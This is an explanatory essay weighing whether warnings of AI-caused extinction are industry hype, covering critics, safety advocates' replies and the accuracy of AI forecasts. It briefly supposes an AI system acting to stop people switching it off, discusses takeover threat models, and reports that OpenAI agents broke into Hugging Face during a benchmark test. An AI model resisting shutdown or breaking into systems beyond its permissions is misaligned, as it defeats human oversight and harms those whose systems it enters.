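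### Goals as descriptions and as causes

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin that the word "goal" exaggerates what language models do. Engineers train a language model by adjusting it to reduce its loss function, a measure of how far its predictions are from the right answers. Seymour accepts that it can be convenient to call this the model's goal. Philosophers call this habit the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so predicts its behaviour. But in his view, a goal in this sense is only a summary of what the machine regularly does. He holds that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat has, and that any purposes it serves are those of the people who designed it.

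Bostrom's argument about superintelligence requires a system with goals that make it act and that generate further goals, such as staying switched on. Being given a task, such as writing a summary, is not enough. Seymour argues that criti-hype exploits the slip from "goal" in the sense of a task to "goal" in Bostrom's sense. If so, the exaggeration begins before anyone makes a forecast, when someone describes a text predictor as an agent with a will of its own.

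Bender has a similar complaint about everyday speech. In *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a KQED podcast episode, she objected to sentences such as "AI needs lots of data". She said that people who want to build these systems are amassing the data, and that leaving those people out makes the systems "sound cooler than they are" and hides who is responsible. She and Hanna trace the habit to the start of the field. In 1956 Marvin Minsky, one of its founders, wrote that human beings were a kind of very complicated machine. A decade or so later, Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements into questions, and was alarmed by how readily people credited it with a mind. Bender and Hanna think AI's promoters still make machines and people seem more alike by exaggerating what the machines can do and belittling people.

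The *AI 2027* team had expected this objection. They told readers who disliked the word "understands" to replace it with "behaves as if it understands". Bender rejected this substitution in *AGI* (2025), an episode of her podcast with Hanna. She said that a reader who believes a chatbot's output is in a very different position from one who knows that it is synthetic text. That difference matters to anyone who takes medical advice from a chatbot, but it matters less to the scenario, where the danger comes from what the systems do and not from how people interpret them.

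Seymour's argument has the same weakness. A thermostat has no inner life, but its setting still helps determine how warm the room gets. Route-planning software has no desires, yet it will add a fuel stop to a long journey, a new aim calculated from the old one. Seymour also describes a language model as a fixed function with no active existence over time. But companies run models as agents, inside programs that store notes and act on the results of earlier steps, so a purpose can persist in the whole system even if it doesn't persist in the model. A system that reliably acted to stop people switching it off would be a problem for them even if it had no inner life. Whether training produces such behaviour is an empirical question that Seymour's conceptual argument can't settle. His argument does refute anyone who infers the danger from the word "goal" alone, since calling a loss function a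 goal is no evidence that a model will act to protect it.

Bender and Hanna make a stronger claim than Seymour needs. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, written after the release of GPT-4, they said that language models cannot reason and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. In *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of their book, the reviewer complains that their picture of AI would have been accurate enough in 2020 but has not advanced since. The reviewer is right about this. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who at first called GPT-4 overrated, were writing by 2026 about rapid progress on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The complaint about language does not depend on the technical claim, because people can also describe a capable machine misleadingly.

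### What inevitability leaves out

Seymour also argues in Jacobin that people who see a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction keep building it because "the risk is the justification". In his account, they reason that if careful people don't build the technology, reckless people will. Such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Seymour quotes an early statement of this fear by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's first backers, who said that climate change would not kill everyone but that AI could make humanity extinct.

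This reasoning persuades only people who think somebody is bound to build AGI, and Bender and Hanna attack that belief. Bender told KQED that "doomers", who expect AI to kill everyone, and "boosters", who expect it to solve every problem, agree about nearly everything. Both think AI is a single thing, imminent and inevitable, and they differ only in "a different twist at the end". She and Hanna want people to be able to say no. Whether anyone builds AGI, if it can be built at all, depends on decisions about money, chips, energy and law. People who believe it will arrive regardless are left to decide only who should build it and how carefully. The existing laboratories are the obvious candidates, and the ones that talk most about danger look the most responsible.

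Several other critics make parts of this argument. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of AGI just over the horizon skews many arguments about what AI is already doing to society. A regulator considering restrictions on a product, for example, has to weigh its known faults against the imagined benefits of its successor. Bender calls a related sales technique "citations to the future", in which people excuse what a system does badly by pointing to what a later one will do. She remarks that nobody accepts a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon because a later one will get 50.

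The critics' evidence comes mostly from what forecasters and companies have written. One example is *AI 2027*, which has two alternative endings. Everyone dies in one of them, and in neither does humanity decide not to build superintelligence. Bender and Hanna devoted a podcast episode to it as an example of "inevitability as hype". *AI 2027* had asked people who disagreed to say so publicly, so that everyone could judge years later who had been right. Hanna replied that she had no wish to debate premises she found absurd, and Bender said they would ridicule the forecasters instead. Their refusal is consistent with their position, because arguing about the date of AGI would concede that the idea makes sense. It also means that listeners learn little about which step in the forecast the critics think would fail.

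Hanna also argued on KQED that doomers and boosters are often the same people, and said that the lead author of *AI 2027* works at OpenAI. He had already left, and months earlier Bender had read out his description as a "former OpenAI researcher" on her and Hanna's podcast. His departure makes him poor evidence that forecasters and builders are the same people.

Bender and Hanna also treat "imminent" and "inevitable" as one belief, although a person can hold either without the other. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which leaves open whether anyone will. The people who signed the pause letter would have had no reason to ask for a pause if they thought nothing could stop AI. The argument applies to a company that keeps building because a less careful rival might get there first.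 To apply it to campaigners who want a ban, critics would have to show that short timelines discourage people from trying to stop AI. Short timelines might equally well alarm people into acting, and nobody quoted here has measured the effect.

### How a forecast becomes official

In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the experts present for their "p(doom)", or probability of doom, a term from internet discussions of AI safety. Their answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna begin *The AI Con* with this scene. They call p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of imaginary scenarios, and suspect that it appeals to the powerful because it lets them imagine themselves as heroes. Narayanan and Kapoor had also criticised such numbers, but for being unreliable.

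Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, start from the idea that people build technologies partly by talking about them. In their theory, talk about a new technology helps it spread, and whoever controls that talk influences what others believe and therefore what they fund, permit and forbid. An existential threat from AGI can in this way become a social fact, which means that it shapes what institutions do because enough people believe in it, whether or not the threat is real.

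Bareis and Ackerl's main example is Britain. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the United Nations General Assembly that hundreds of experts had signed the extinction statement, and called their view an "expert consensus". Many experts disagreed, and leaders of AI companies were among the signatories. The government put its new AI taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written of "God-like AI", and Hogarth recruited researchers with experience at DeepMind and at organisations concerned with existential risk. Also in September, the government quietly disbanded its independent advisory board on AI ethics. Bareis and Ackerl see a wider pattern in which the story of catastrophic AI shapes policy and creates political lock-in, making earlier choices hard to reverse. For instance, once an institute employs people to study extinction, they have jobs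 and a budget to defend.

Critics describe several ways a claim can gain authority before it reaches policymakers. In their Scientific American article, Hanna and Bender blame company research. A 155-page paper by Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and OpenAI reported that its systems could solve problems that were not in their training data. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI would not disclose the data. Hanna and Bender call such work "junk science" and complain that doomers then cite it to policymakers. Their objection to the secrecy is a good one, but a finding that outsiders cannot check may still be true, and later models can be tested on problems written after their training.

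Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, is more concerned with broadcasters. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on September 9, 2026 that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that its leaders now seem to believe it. He therefore wants critics to attack the framing instead of the probabilities. Tech Policy Press' *As the AI Bubble Deflates, the Ethics of Hype* quotes a similar worry from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who edited a collection of papers on AI hype. She said terms such as "God-like AI" distort what the press and the public know and lead to misguided political decisions.

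Weiss-Blatt's complaint, like that of Westerstrand and colleagues, depends on the warnings being wrong. Repeated warnings also turned the dangers of smoking and ozone depletion into social facts, with institutions and budgets, and few people regret that. Westerstrand and colleagues recognise this and test the extinction argument against three standards from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A contribution to public discussion should be true, sincere, and right by norms that the people affected could accept. They conclude that the extinction argument falls short on all three.

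Their case against the truth of these warnings is philosophical. They argue that intelligence arises from living in a body among other people and is not a property of matter in the brain, so no amount of computation will produce it. But they treat intelligence and consciousness together. A machine might share nothing of human life and still be better than any person at breaking into computers, and the danger requires only that kind of ability.

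Westerstrand and colleagues question the sincerity of some warnings by pointing to people with money at stake. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned about AGI while leading a company whose mission was to build it, and the company lobbied to weaken European rules while he publicly called for regulation. Elon Musk signed the pause letter while apparently investing in an AI company of his own. Westerstrand and colleagues concede that some people sincerely believe the warnings, that nobody can inspect a speaker's motives, and that they chose examples rather than surveying the whole debate. They also object that the argument rests on norms drawn from Western ideas of individual freedom and from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. Many people would reject longtermism, but they can still object to dying within ten years without accepting it.

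The British case shows that ministers took up the warning and brought in people who believed it, but not that repetition alone persuaded them. They may have found the arguments good. Ministers also met opposition in October 2023, when more than a hundred organisations wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to protest that industry voices dominated his summit on AI safety.

### Similar charges from other directions

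Some people share these critics' impatience with predictions of doom but few of their other views. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that language models are unreliable, thinks that many risks from AI are real. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected extinction by 2030 as an absurd fantasy and said that constant attention to such stories had made matters worse. But he defended Coxon against people who had lied about his career or portrayed him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative. Marcus valued Coxon's post as testimony about what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic believe. A researcher is well placed to report his colleagues' fears, but his report doesn't show that those fears are accurate.

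The computer scientist Cal Newport objects to how AI companies deliver their warnings. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines that Ford publishes a handsome report, with an animated graphic, saying that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this as long as "less cautious" carmakers exist. Serazio would call such a report good advertising, whereas Newport objects that no responsible manufacturer would behave this way. His objection is stronger if the warning is true, because a company that really expected fires would have to stop selling trucks. It therefore applies to the companies, but not to outsiders who warn of the same danger.

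Investors and officials who want less regulation make a different accusation, that AI companies spread fear to get rules that favor them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has said much the same about companies that want restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and modify. A draft on the personal website fromjason.xyz describes talk of doom as a strategy to kill open-source AI and leave the technology to a few billionaires.

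The argument has a plausible mechanism, in which frightened legislators require licences, safety tests and close control over who can use a powerful model. Smaller rivals may struggle with the cost, and developers of open models cannot comply at all if the law requires them to monitor users or withdraw a model after release. The mechanism works whatever customers and investors believe about AI, as long as legislators are afraid.

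Sacks and LeCun reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Bender and Hanna about what governments should do. Bender and Hanna want firm rules against the harms AI already causes, and they dismissed the voluntary promises that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 as toothless. They accuse the industry of using warnings of catastrophe to escape serious regulation, while Sacks accuses part of it of using them to obtain regulation. A company could do both, by welcoming rules that burden its rivals and resisting those that affect its own products, but evidence for one accusation does not necessarily support the other. Sacks and LeCun also had interests of their own, since Sacks had made his career investing in technology companies and Meta released open models while LeCun worked there.

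### Harm from AI that works

Some people on the critics' own side think that calling AI's dangers hype has become a mistake. The day after Jacobin published Seymour's essay, it ran a reply by Leigh Phillips, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips urged the left to stop dismissing the dangers as criti-hype and whistleblowers as "tech bros", and to work out how organised labour and state regulation could confront those dangers together.

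In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer object on different grounds. They do not believe that language models think or scheme, and they agree that people should correct false claims. But they point out that calling something hype is making a technical claim that a tool cannot do what its sellers promise. They argue that if all the hype vanished, hardly any of the problems would go with it, because the powerful would still be using AI for the same political ends.

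Blix and Glimmer's simplest example is propaganda. People who want to flood public debate with images and text that nobody has to take responsibility for can already do it, and a better model would not make that less harmful. Their other example is the American government's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which uses AI to look for foreign students whose speech conflicts with US foreign policy and cancels their visas. Such a system will flag the wrong people, but they argue that these errors help if the aim is to deport more people and frighten the rest into silence. More false matches mean more cancelled visas, and because nobody can predict who will be caught, everyone has a reason to keep quiet.

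Blix and Glimmer's argument conflicts with Bender and Hanna's on facial recognition. For Bender and Hanna, the arrest of Robert Williams shows what happens when police trust an oversold machine. Blix and Glimmer reply that a machine that never confused two faces would still serve a racist system of policing. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, goes further in *Extinction-level capitalism*, arguing that AI could gradually corrode democracy by working exactly as intended, without any malicious user, because it would strengthen the existing trend towards concentrated wealth.

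Anyone whose whole case is that AI is weaker than it looks loses part of that case each time the technology improves, while the harms that Blix, Glimmer and Butterick describe remain or grow. Their criticism also brings these writers closer to safety advocates, who fear capable systems too, although Blix and Glimmer fear the people who control those systems.

Blix and Glimmer's last example is wages. They agree with Bender and Hanna that announcements about AI replacing workers are advertisements, but add that workers hear a threat where investors and employers hear a sales pitch. The threat can hold down workers' pay even if the machine does the job badly, because an employer may accept somewhat worse work at a much lower price, as buyers of cheap furniture do. An exaggerated forecast of mass unemployment can therefore do damage before anyone has tested it, whether a company issues it as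 a promise or a critic repeats it as a warning.

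## The safety advocates' replies

Most of the safety advocates' replies concern motive. Advocates argue that a speaker's motive has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, that people worried about it long before any company could profit from the worry, and that some who warn have given up money to do so. They also argue that silence would be worse than whatever harm the warnings do. Some advocates agree with the critics that talk of imminent AGI can speed up its development.

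### What a motive can show

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. The online supplement to their book answers "No" to the question *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. It does not defend the executives, who may well be using talk of danger to advertise, or to please worried researchers and lawmakers. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that the executives' motives have no bearing on "how smart machines would behave", so whether a warning is profitable does not determine whether it is true.

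This reply is a good answer to anyone who infers that a warning is exaggerated because the speaker gains by it. Philosophers call that inference the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of where it came from. But a speaker's motive does affect how much a warning should change a reader's estimate of the danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is catastrophically dangerous, and that a disinterested expert would raise the alarm 80% of the time if it were and 20% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' theorem, hearing the expert's alarm should raise the reader's estimate to about 31%. Hearing the alarm from a salesman who would raise it 80% of the time in either case should leave the estimate at 10%.

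A sales motive can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger without making it evidence of safety. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the speaker were more likely to give it when there was no danger than when there was. This could happen if a company with a dangerous product kept quiet for fear of regulators, while a company with a disappointing one exaggerated its dangers.

Marx urges caution about the industry's warnings, but he asks only that people discount them in this way, and many already do. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, saw the suspicion that Coxon's resignation was a publicity stunt as a sign of how deeply people distrust everyone in the industry.

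Soares and Yudkowsky want readers to set aside the question of trust and judge the arguments about AI for themselves. Few readers can do this, because whether training will give a machine goals that nobody intended is a technical question, and most people have to rely on someone else's answer. Soares and Yudkowsky's own supplement cites other people's concern, including that of a Nobel laureate, the most cited living scientist, whistleblowers and "hundreds of visibly nervous researchers". If these people's worry matters, their reasons for it matter too. The supplement also lists the late Pope, members of Congress and Lina Khan, who presumably learned of the danger from researchers. Their concern is evidence that the warning has spread, but it adds little to the case that the warning is correct.

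The supplement also contains some evidence about the executives. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, but not that threat. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that the laboratories routinely play the danger down, the opposite of what one would expect if the hype charge were true. One omission is weak support for "routinely", especially as Altman signed the extinction statement two weeks after he testified. The omission does suggest that he adjusts his message to his audience, but a critic could say that good salesmen also do this.

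These replies do not address the critics' claims about the warnings' effects. A writer quoted in *Moderate apocalypses*, a discussion on the web forum MetaFilter, considers it "immaterial" whether OpenAI's founders believed in the risks. The writer thinks that many clearly did, but that the risks "serve marketing purposes regardless". Soares and Yudkowsky could accept this as a reason to distrust OpenAI, but it would not make them worry less about superintelligence.

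### Warnings older than the companies

In Prospect, Ball describes the destruction of humanity by AI as a story the industry itself has imposed. If he means that the industry came up with it, he is wrong. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal Science that people who start a machine they cannot interfere with had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want. Five years later I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would design even better machines. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

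Together, these three set out most of the modern argument, including recursive self-improvement. In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that became MIRI. He first wanted it to hasten superintelligence, but changed its purpose after he concluded that superintelligence would be dangerous by default. DeepMind was founded in 2010. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

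Soares and Yudkowsky say that people at MIRI told Altman and Musk, before the two founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say people at MIRI also advised Dario Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against pressing on with ever larger AI systems, the work that led to large language models. If this account is right, some of today's executives first heard the warning from people who didn't want them to build the technology.

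David Krueger, an AI researcher, made the same argument from history to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said people had pushed a story that the idea of human extinction was a "corporate PR stunt". He called the story "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades. He had worked in the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

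Krueger's dates show that the companies did not invent the worry, but they don't explain why an executive repeats it today, since a company can put an old and sincere idea to commercial use. Krueger partly concedes this, saying that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate the risks "to hype up their product or something". His own explanation is that they are desperate. They believe they are a few years from building something that scares them, and they would like somebody to step in and defuse the race, but they don't think anybody can. He told the committee that they keep building for three reasons: they expect that others will do it if they don't, they want to make "tons of money", and some of them would welcome AI replacing humanity as the next step in evolution. In his account, greed helps explain why the companies build AI, but it isn't the main reason they warn about it.

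The long history of these warnings is better evidence that people sincerely fear the danger than that they can judge when it will arrive. I. J. Good wrongly thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Advocates can cite Turing and Wiener to show that the fear of losing control is not a marketing invention, but those earlier warnings don't support Coxon's claim about the end of this decade.

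The history also suggests a commercial motive that critics seldom mention, which is recruitment. Many of the researchers whom OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to hire already feared superintelligence, and a company that recruits such people has to sound as though it shares their fear. Soares and Yudkowsky raise this possibility when they ask whether executives want to look like "the good guys". Warnings made to attract recruits would be self-interested even if they had no effect on investors.

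Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, has also written against the marketing theory, and advocates who took up her theme have listed other facts it would have to explain. Some AI companies rarely mention catastrophe, though they would have the same reason to if such talk sold products. The companies that do mention it also fund safety research and have accepted limits on themselves. OpenAI, for example, began as a non-profit whose board could dismiss its chief executive. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, after investors and most of the staff objected. The founders may have meant this limit seriously in 2015, but it failed the first time the board used it, so it is poor evidence that the company will put safety before its business.

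### Warnings made at a cost

A financial motive does not easily explain why people warn about AI when they stand to lose money by doing so. Coxon, who gave up unvested equity, is one example. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, is a clearer one because he could have kept the money by leaving quietly. He left OpenAI in 2024, having lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI, and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected refusing to cost him equity that he put at about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the condition after press reports, so he kept the equity, but he could not have known this would happen when he refused.

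Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on his employer. He was 75 and also said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, had spent most of his career at the University of Montreal and had no such employer to leave. In 2023 he said he felt lost about his life's work.

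*Seeking feedback on AIS x-risk post for general public*, a draft on a forum of the effective altruism movement, claims that AI experts in general are "giving up their income and prestige" to warn people. Kokotajlo would have given up income if OpenAI had held to its terms. Hinton, however, did not give up prestige, since he received his Nobel Prize more than a year after he began to warn. The draft also mentions a survey of 559 published AI researchers, whose average estimates of the chance that AI destroys human civilisation were 5 to 14%. The survey does not establish the true risk, but it is useful evidence that the worry extends beyond people with something to gain, because a researcher filling in a questionnaire is not selling shares or seeking fame.

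Critics answer that money is only one kind of reward. According to the summary published with the Jacobin essay, insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is "maximally important". Public attention can be a reward too. Kokotajlo became far better known through *AI 2027* than he had been at OpenAI, Soares and Yudkowsky's book was a bestseller, and Marcus called Coxon "the media darling of the moment" after Anderson Cooper interviewed him on television. Donors also fund a non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025 to develop safer AI.

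These rewards are real but less certain than vested equity, and some of the attention Coxon received was unpleasant. Some of his attackers called him an entry-level employee, though he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. The critics of AI also write books, host podcasts and appear on television. Since either side can win fame by taking a strong position, an observer cannot use the desire for fame to judge which side is right.

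A sacrifice shows that the person believes the warning, but people have made great sacrifices for false beliefs. Several prominent critics now accept that the belief is sincere and attack its basis. Doctorow (2026), in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, compares AI companies to people who lock themselves in the bathroom, hold torches under their chins and moan "AI" until they terrify themselves. He thinks this explains how a company can hire staff to sell its product to other businesses while panicking about a 10% chance that the product ends humanity.

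With that explanation, Doctorow drops the claim that the fear is an act, and so also the charge that it is a deliberate sales pitch. His account of how the fear arose has the same weakness as an argument from motive, because people can talk each other into a belief that happens to be correct. A hundred frightened colleagues in a closed group shouldn't be counted as a hundred independent witnesses, but whether they are wrong depends on what the machines can do.

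Cal Newport has moved in a similar direction. His *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* discusses a test in July 2026 during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He grants that OpenAI's interest in a stock market listing might have put pressure on staff to do well on the benchmark involved. But the more he has talked to sources connected to the companies, the more he thinks that a commitment to futurist ideas drives much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from them, and considers the mayhem avoidable. Newport therefore doesn't treat sincerity as a defence, as someone who only pretended to believe in superintelligence might take fewer risks to reach it.

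People outside the companies can also be less independent of them than they seem. *Against credulous AI hype*, written for effective altruists, criticizes Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast popular in that movement. Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos and declined to release it. Wiblin treated the decision as costly because he thought a release would probably push the company's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. His critic replied that Wiblin gave no source for the figure and had not considered whether Anthropic was hyping a model that was not ready ahead of its stock market listing. Wiblin has no product to sell here, but if his critic is right, he passed on a company's account of itself, as Vinsel accused academics of doing in 2021.

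The disagreement about Mythos also shows that a sacrifice is good evidence only if outsiders know roughly what the person gave up and that the person expected to lose it. Kokotajlo's refusal meets both conditions, because his equity had a value and OpenAI's own paperwork threatened it. Outsiders could not test the unreleased model, so they can only guess how much revenue was lost by holding it back, and the sacrifice could be enormous or nothing.

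### The costs of saying nothing

Advocates can answer that warnings are worth giving even if they help AI companies to some extent, because people who have never heard of a danger cannot prepare for it. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, wrote that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything remotely like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth dies. He then asked why the leading companies don't stop if they are so worried. If Krueger is right that each company expects a rival to carry on, none will stop alone, and only governments can stop them all. Governments are unlikely to try if the people who expect a catastrophe don't say so.

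*The basic argument for AI safety*, another essay from the effective altruists' forum, makes a more cautious case that does not require Soares's confidence. It starts from the principle that people should not neglect credible near-term risks of human extinction or disempowerment. It counts a risk as credible if there is "even a 1% chance" that within ten years somebody develops a technology that humanity cannot be confident of surviving. This is a lower bar than a 1% chance of extinction, since humanity might well survive such a technology. If the technology, once developed, had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, a 1% chance of developing it would mean a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is still eight million expected deaths.

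Narayanan and Kapoor, who put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, would object that nobody can justify the 1%. The essay puts that burden on those who want to do nothing. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the principle calls only for urgent investigation and investment in precautions, and the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor favour is a precaution too. A ban on superintelligence needs a much stronger case than a research budget does, and a 1% chance alone will not persuade many people to accept a ban.

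One reader of the essay denied that anybody is neglecting the risk. Major AI companies, many other organisations and some governments take it very seriously, the reader wrote, almost every university studies AI, and safety research receives "massive funds". This is a form of the distraction argument, because money and attention spent on a well-served cause might do more good elsewhere. But a university that studies AI is not necessarily studying how to keep it under control. Earlier warnings also helped to attract this attention, so it is poor evidence that people should never have issued them.

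The argument that silence would do harm answers a conclusion some people draw from the critics' five assertions, that those who expect a catastrophe should keep quiet. It doesn't rebut any of the assertions themselves. It also justifies only honest warnings. Someone who believes there is a 1% chance of disaster has a duty to say 1%, and may not say 50% just to get more attention. False alarms do harm too. They add to the public suspicion that Jones complained of, and they hurt the next person who has something true to report.

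### Advocates who feared feeding a race

Safety advocates worried about the side effects of their own warnings years before anyone spoke of criti-hype. In 2011 Bostrom published a paper on information hazards, meaning true information that can do harm when it spreads. One kind arises when people draw attention to a powerful idea and so bring it to those who would misuse it. News that AGI is near could have this effect. Companies and governments that hear it may rush to build AGI before a rival does, and people who think they are in a race have less time for safety. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, warned that even talk of an AI race could lead people to cut corners, whether or not a race had begun. The same year, MIRI announced that it would keep its new research private by default to avoid helping anyone build AGI sooner.

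The history of the AI companies gives the critics some support. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI, had organised. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, and somebody would probably have funded AGI research anyway. But he was describing his own company, and Soares and Yudkowsky agree that people at MIRI talked to its founders before it started. The founders took seriously the claim that AI could be immensely powerful and dangerous, but ignored the advice not to build it.

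Safety advocates who kept quiet about their forecasts agree with the critics that announcing imminent AGI brings money and effort into building it. They disagree about whether the announcement is true. The advocates kept quiet because they thought AGI might really be near and did not want to hasten it, while the critics want forecasters to stop because they think AGI is nowhere in sight. Even good evidence that investors respond to warnings therefore cannot settle which group is right about the technology. Someone convinced that AGI is imminent can admit that saying so mostly creates hype without having any reason to revise the forecast.

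Some advocates argue that AGI is near and could kill everyone, and that people should therefore stop building it. In their experience, policymakers and funders accept the premises but treat the conclusion as an empty phrase for calming the public. The theory that warnings are good advertising depends on a similar half-belief, in which customers and investors think AI is powerful enough to pay for but not so dangerous that the industry should be closed down. Other advocates find the theory bizarre because a public that really expected AI to destroy the world would harm the companies far more than any rule about biased software or lost jobs. The critics' best answer is that most people hear predictions of extinction as boasts and don't take them literally.

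The case for keeping quiet was strongest when few investors had heard of AGI. Since ChatGPT, AI companies have not needed predictions of doom to attract money or engineers, and one more warning can add little to the race. Keeping quiet has also hurt the advocates who did it. Some worked on policy behind the scenes, and others in the movement now think this was a mistake because it looked secretive and left officials without the public support they would need to act.

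Those who do speak out can at least ask for measures the industry would not want. Krueger, for example, proposed to the Canadian committee denying everyone in the world the huge stocks of chips, and the energy for data centres, that the race depends on. Critics are suspicious when the suggested remedy for dangerous AI is more AI research. That is a fair complaint about a company that warns of catastrophe and then asks for money to build a safer model, but it does not apply to Krueger's proposal.

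## Are the claims about capability and dates exaggerated?

A warning is hype if the evidence at the time did not support it. Later events can only partly settle that, because luck also affects whether a forecast comes true. A long record of forecasts is more informative, especially if the errors are mostly in one direction. If people habitually exaggerate AI, their forecasts should repeatedly overestimate progress.

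People often conflate three questions: what AI can do, how fast people adopt it, and whether it will cause a catastrophe. Those who expected rapid progress have predicted the first well and the second unevenly, but their predictions about the third have hardly been tested.

### Forecasts by people who warn

Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He predicted training runs costing $100 million, models that reason step by step before answering, and sweeping controls on exports of AI chips. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the date could take the essay for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Alexander is Kokotajlo's co-author, but Narayanan and Kapoor also praised the technical predictions. Some of his wrong predictions were too cautious. Kokotajlo expected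 AI to match expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of an online league in 2022.

But many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers remember this essay because its predictions did well. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because it was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2027, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered the single most likely year (their mode). Their medians, the dates they thought equally likely to be too early or too late, ran from 2028 to 2031. These figures are consistent, since a mode can fall before a median when there is a long tail of later dates. But readers can easily mistake the title for the forecast, and Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 to prevent this.

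In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in the scenario's first year had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on a test of repairing real software, and the best model managed 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded their prediction of $18 billion. The scenario placed the climb to superintelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

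They graded their own predictions, but not generously, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% or more from the start. They also disclosed an error in their published graph of the length of coding tasks AI could complete. Progress matched a corrected curve but ran at only two-thirds of the pace on the published one, and critics can fairly hold them to what they published.

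Other forecasters erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey taken before the results were known. Respondents expected a score of 88% on the same software test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

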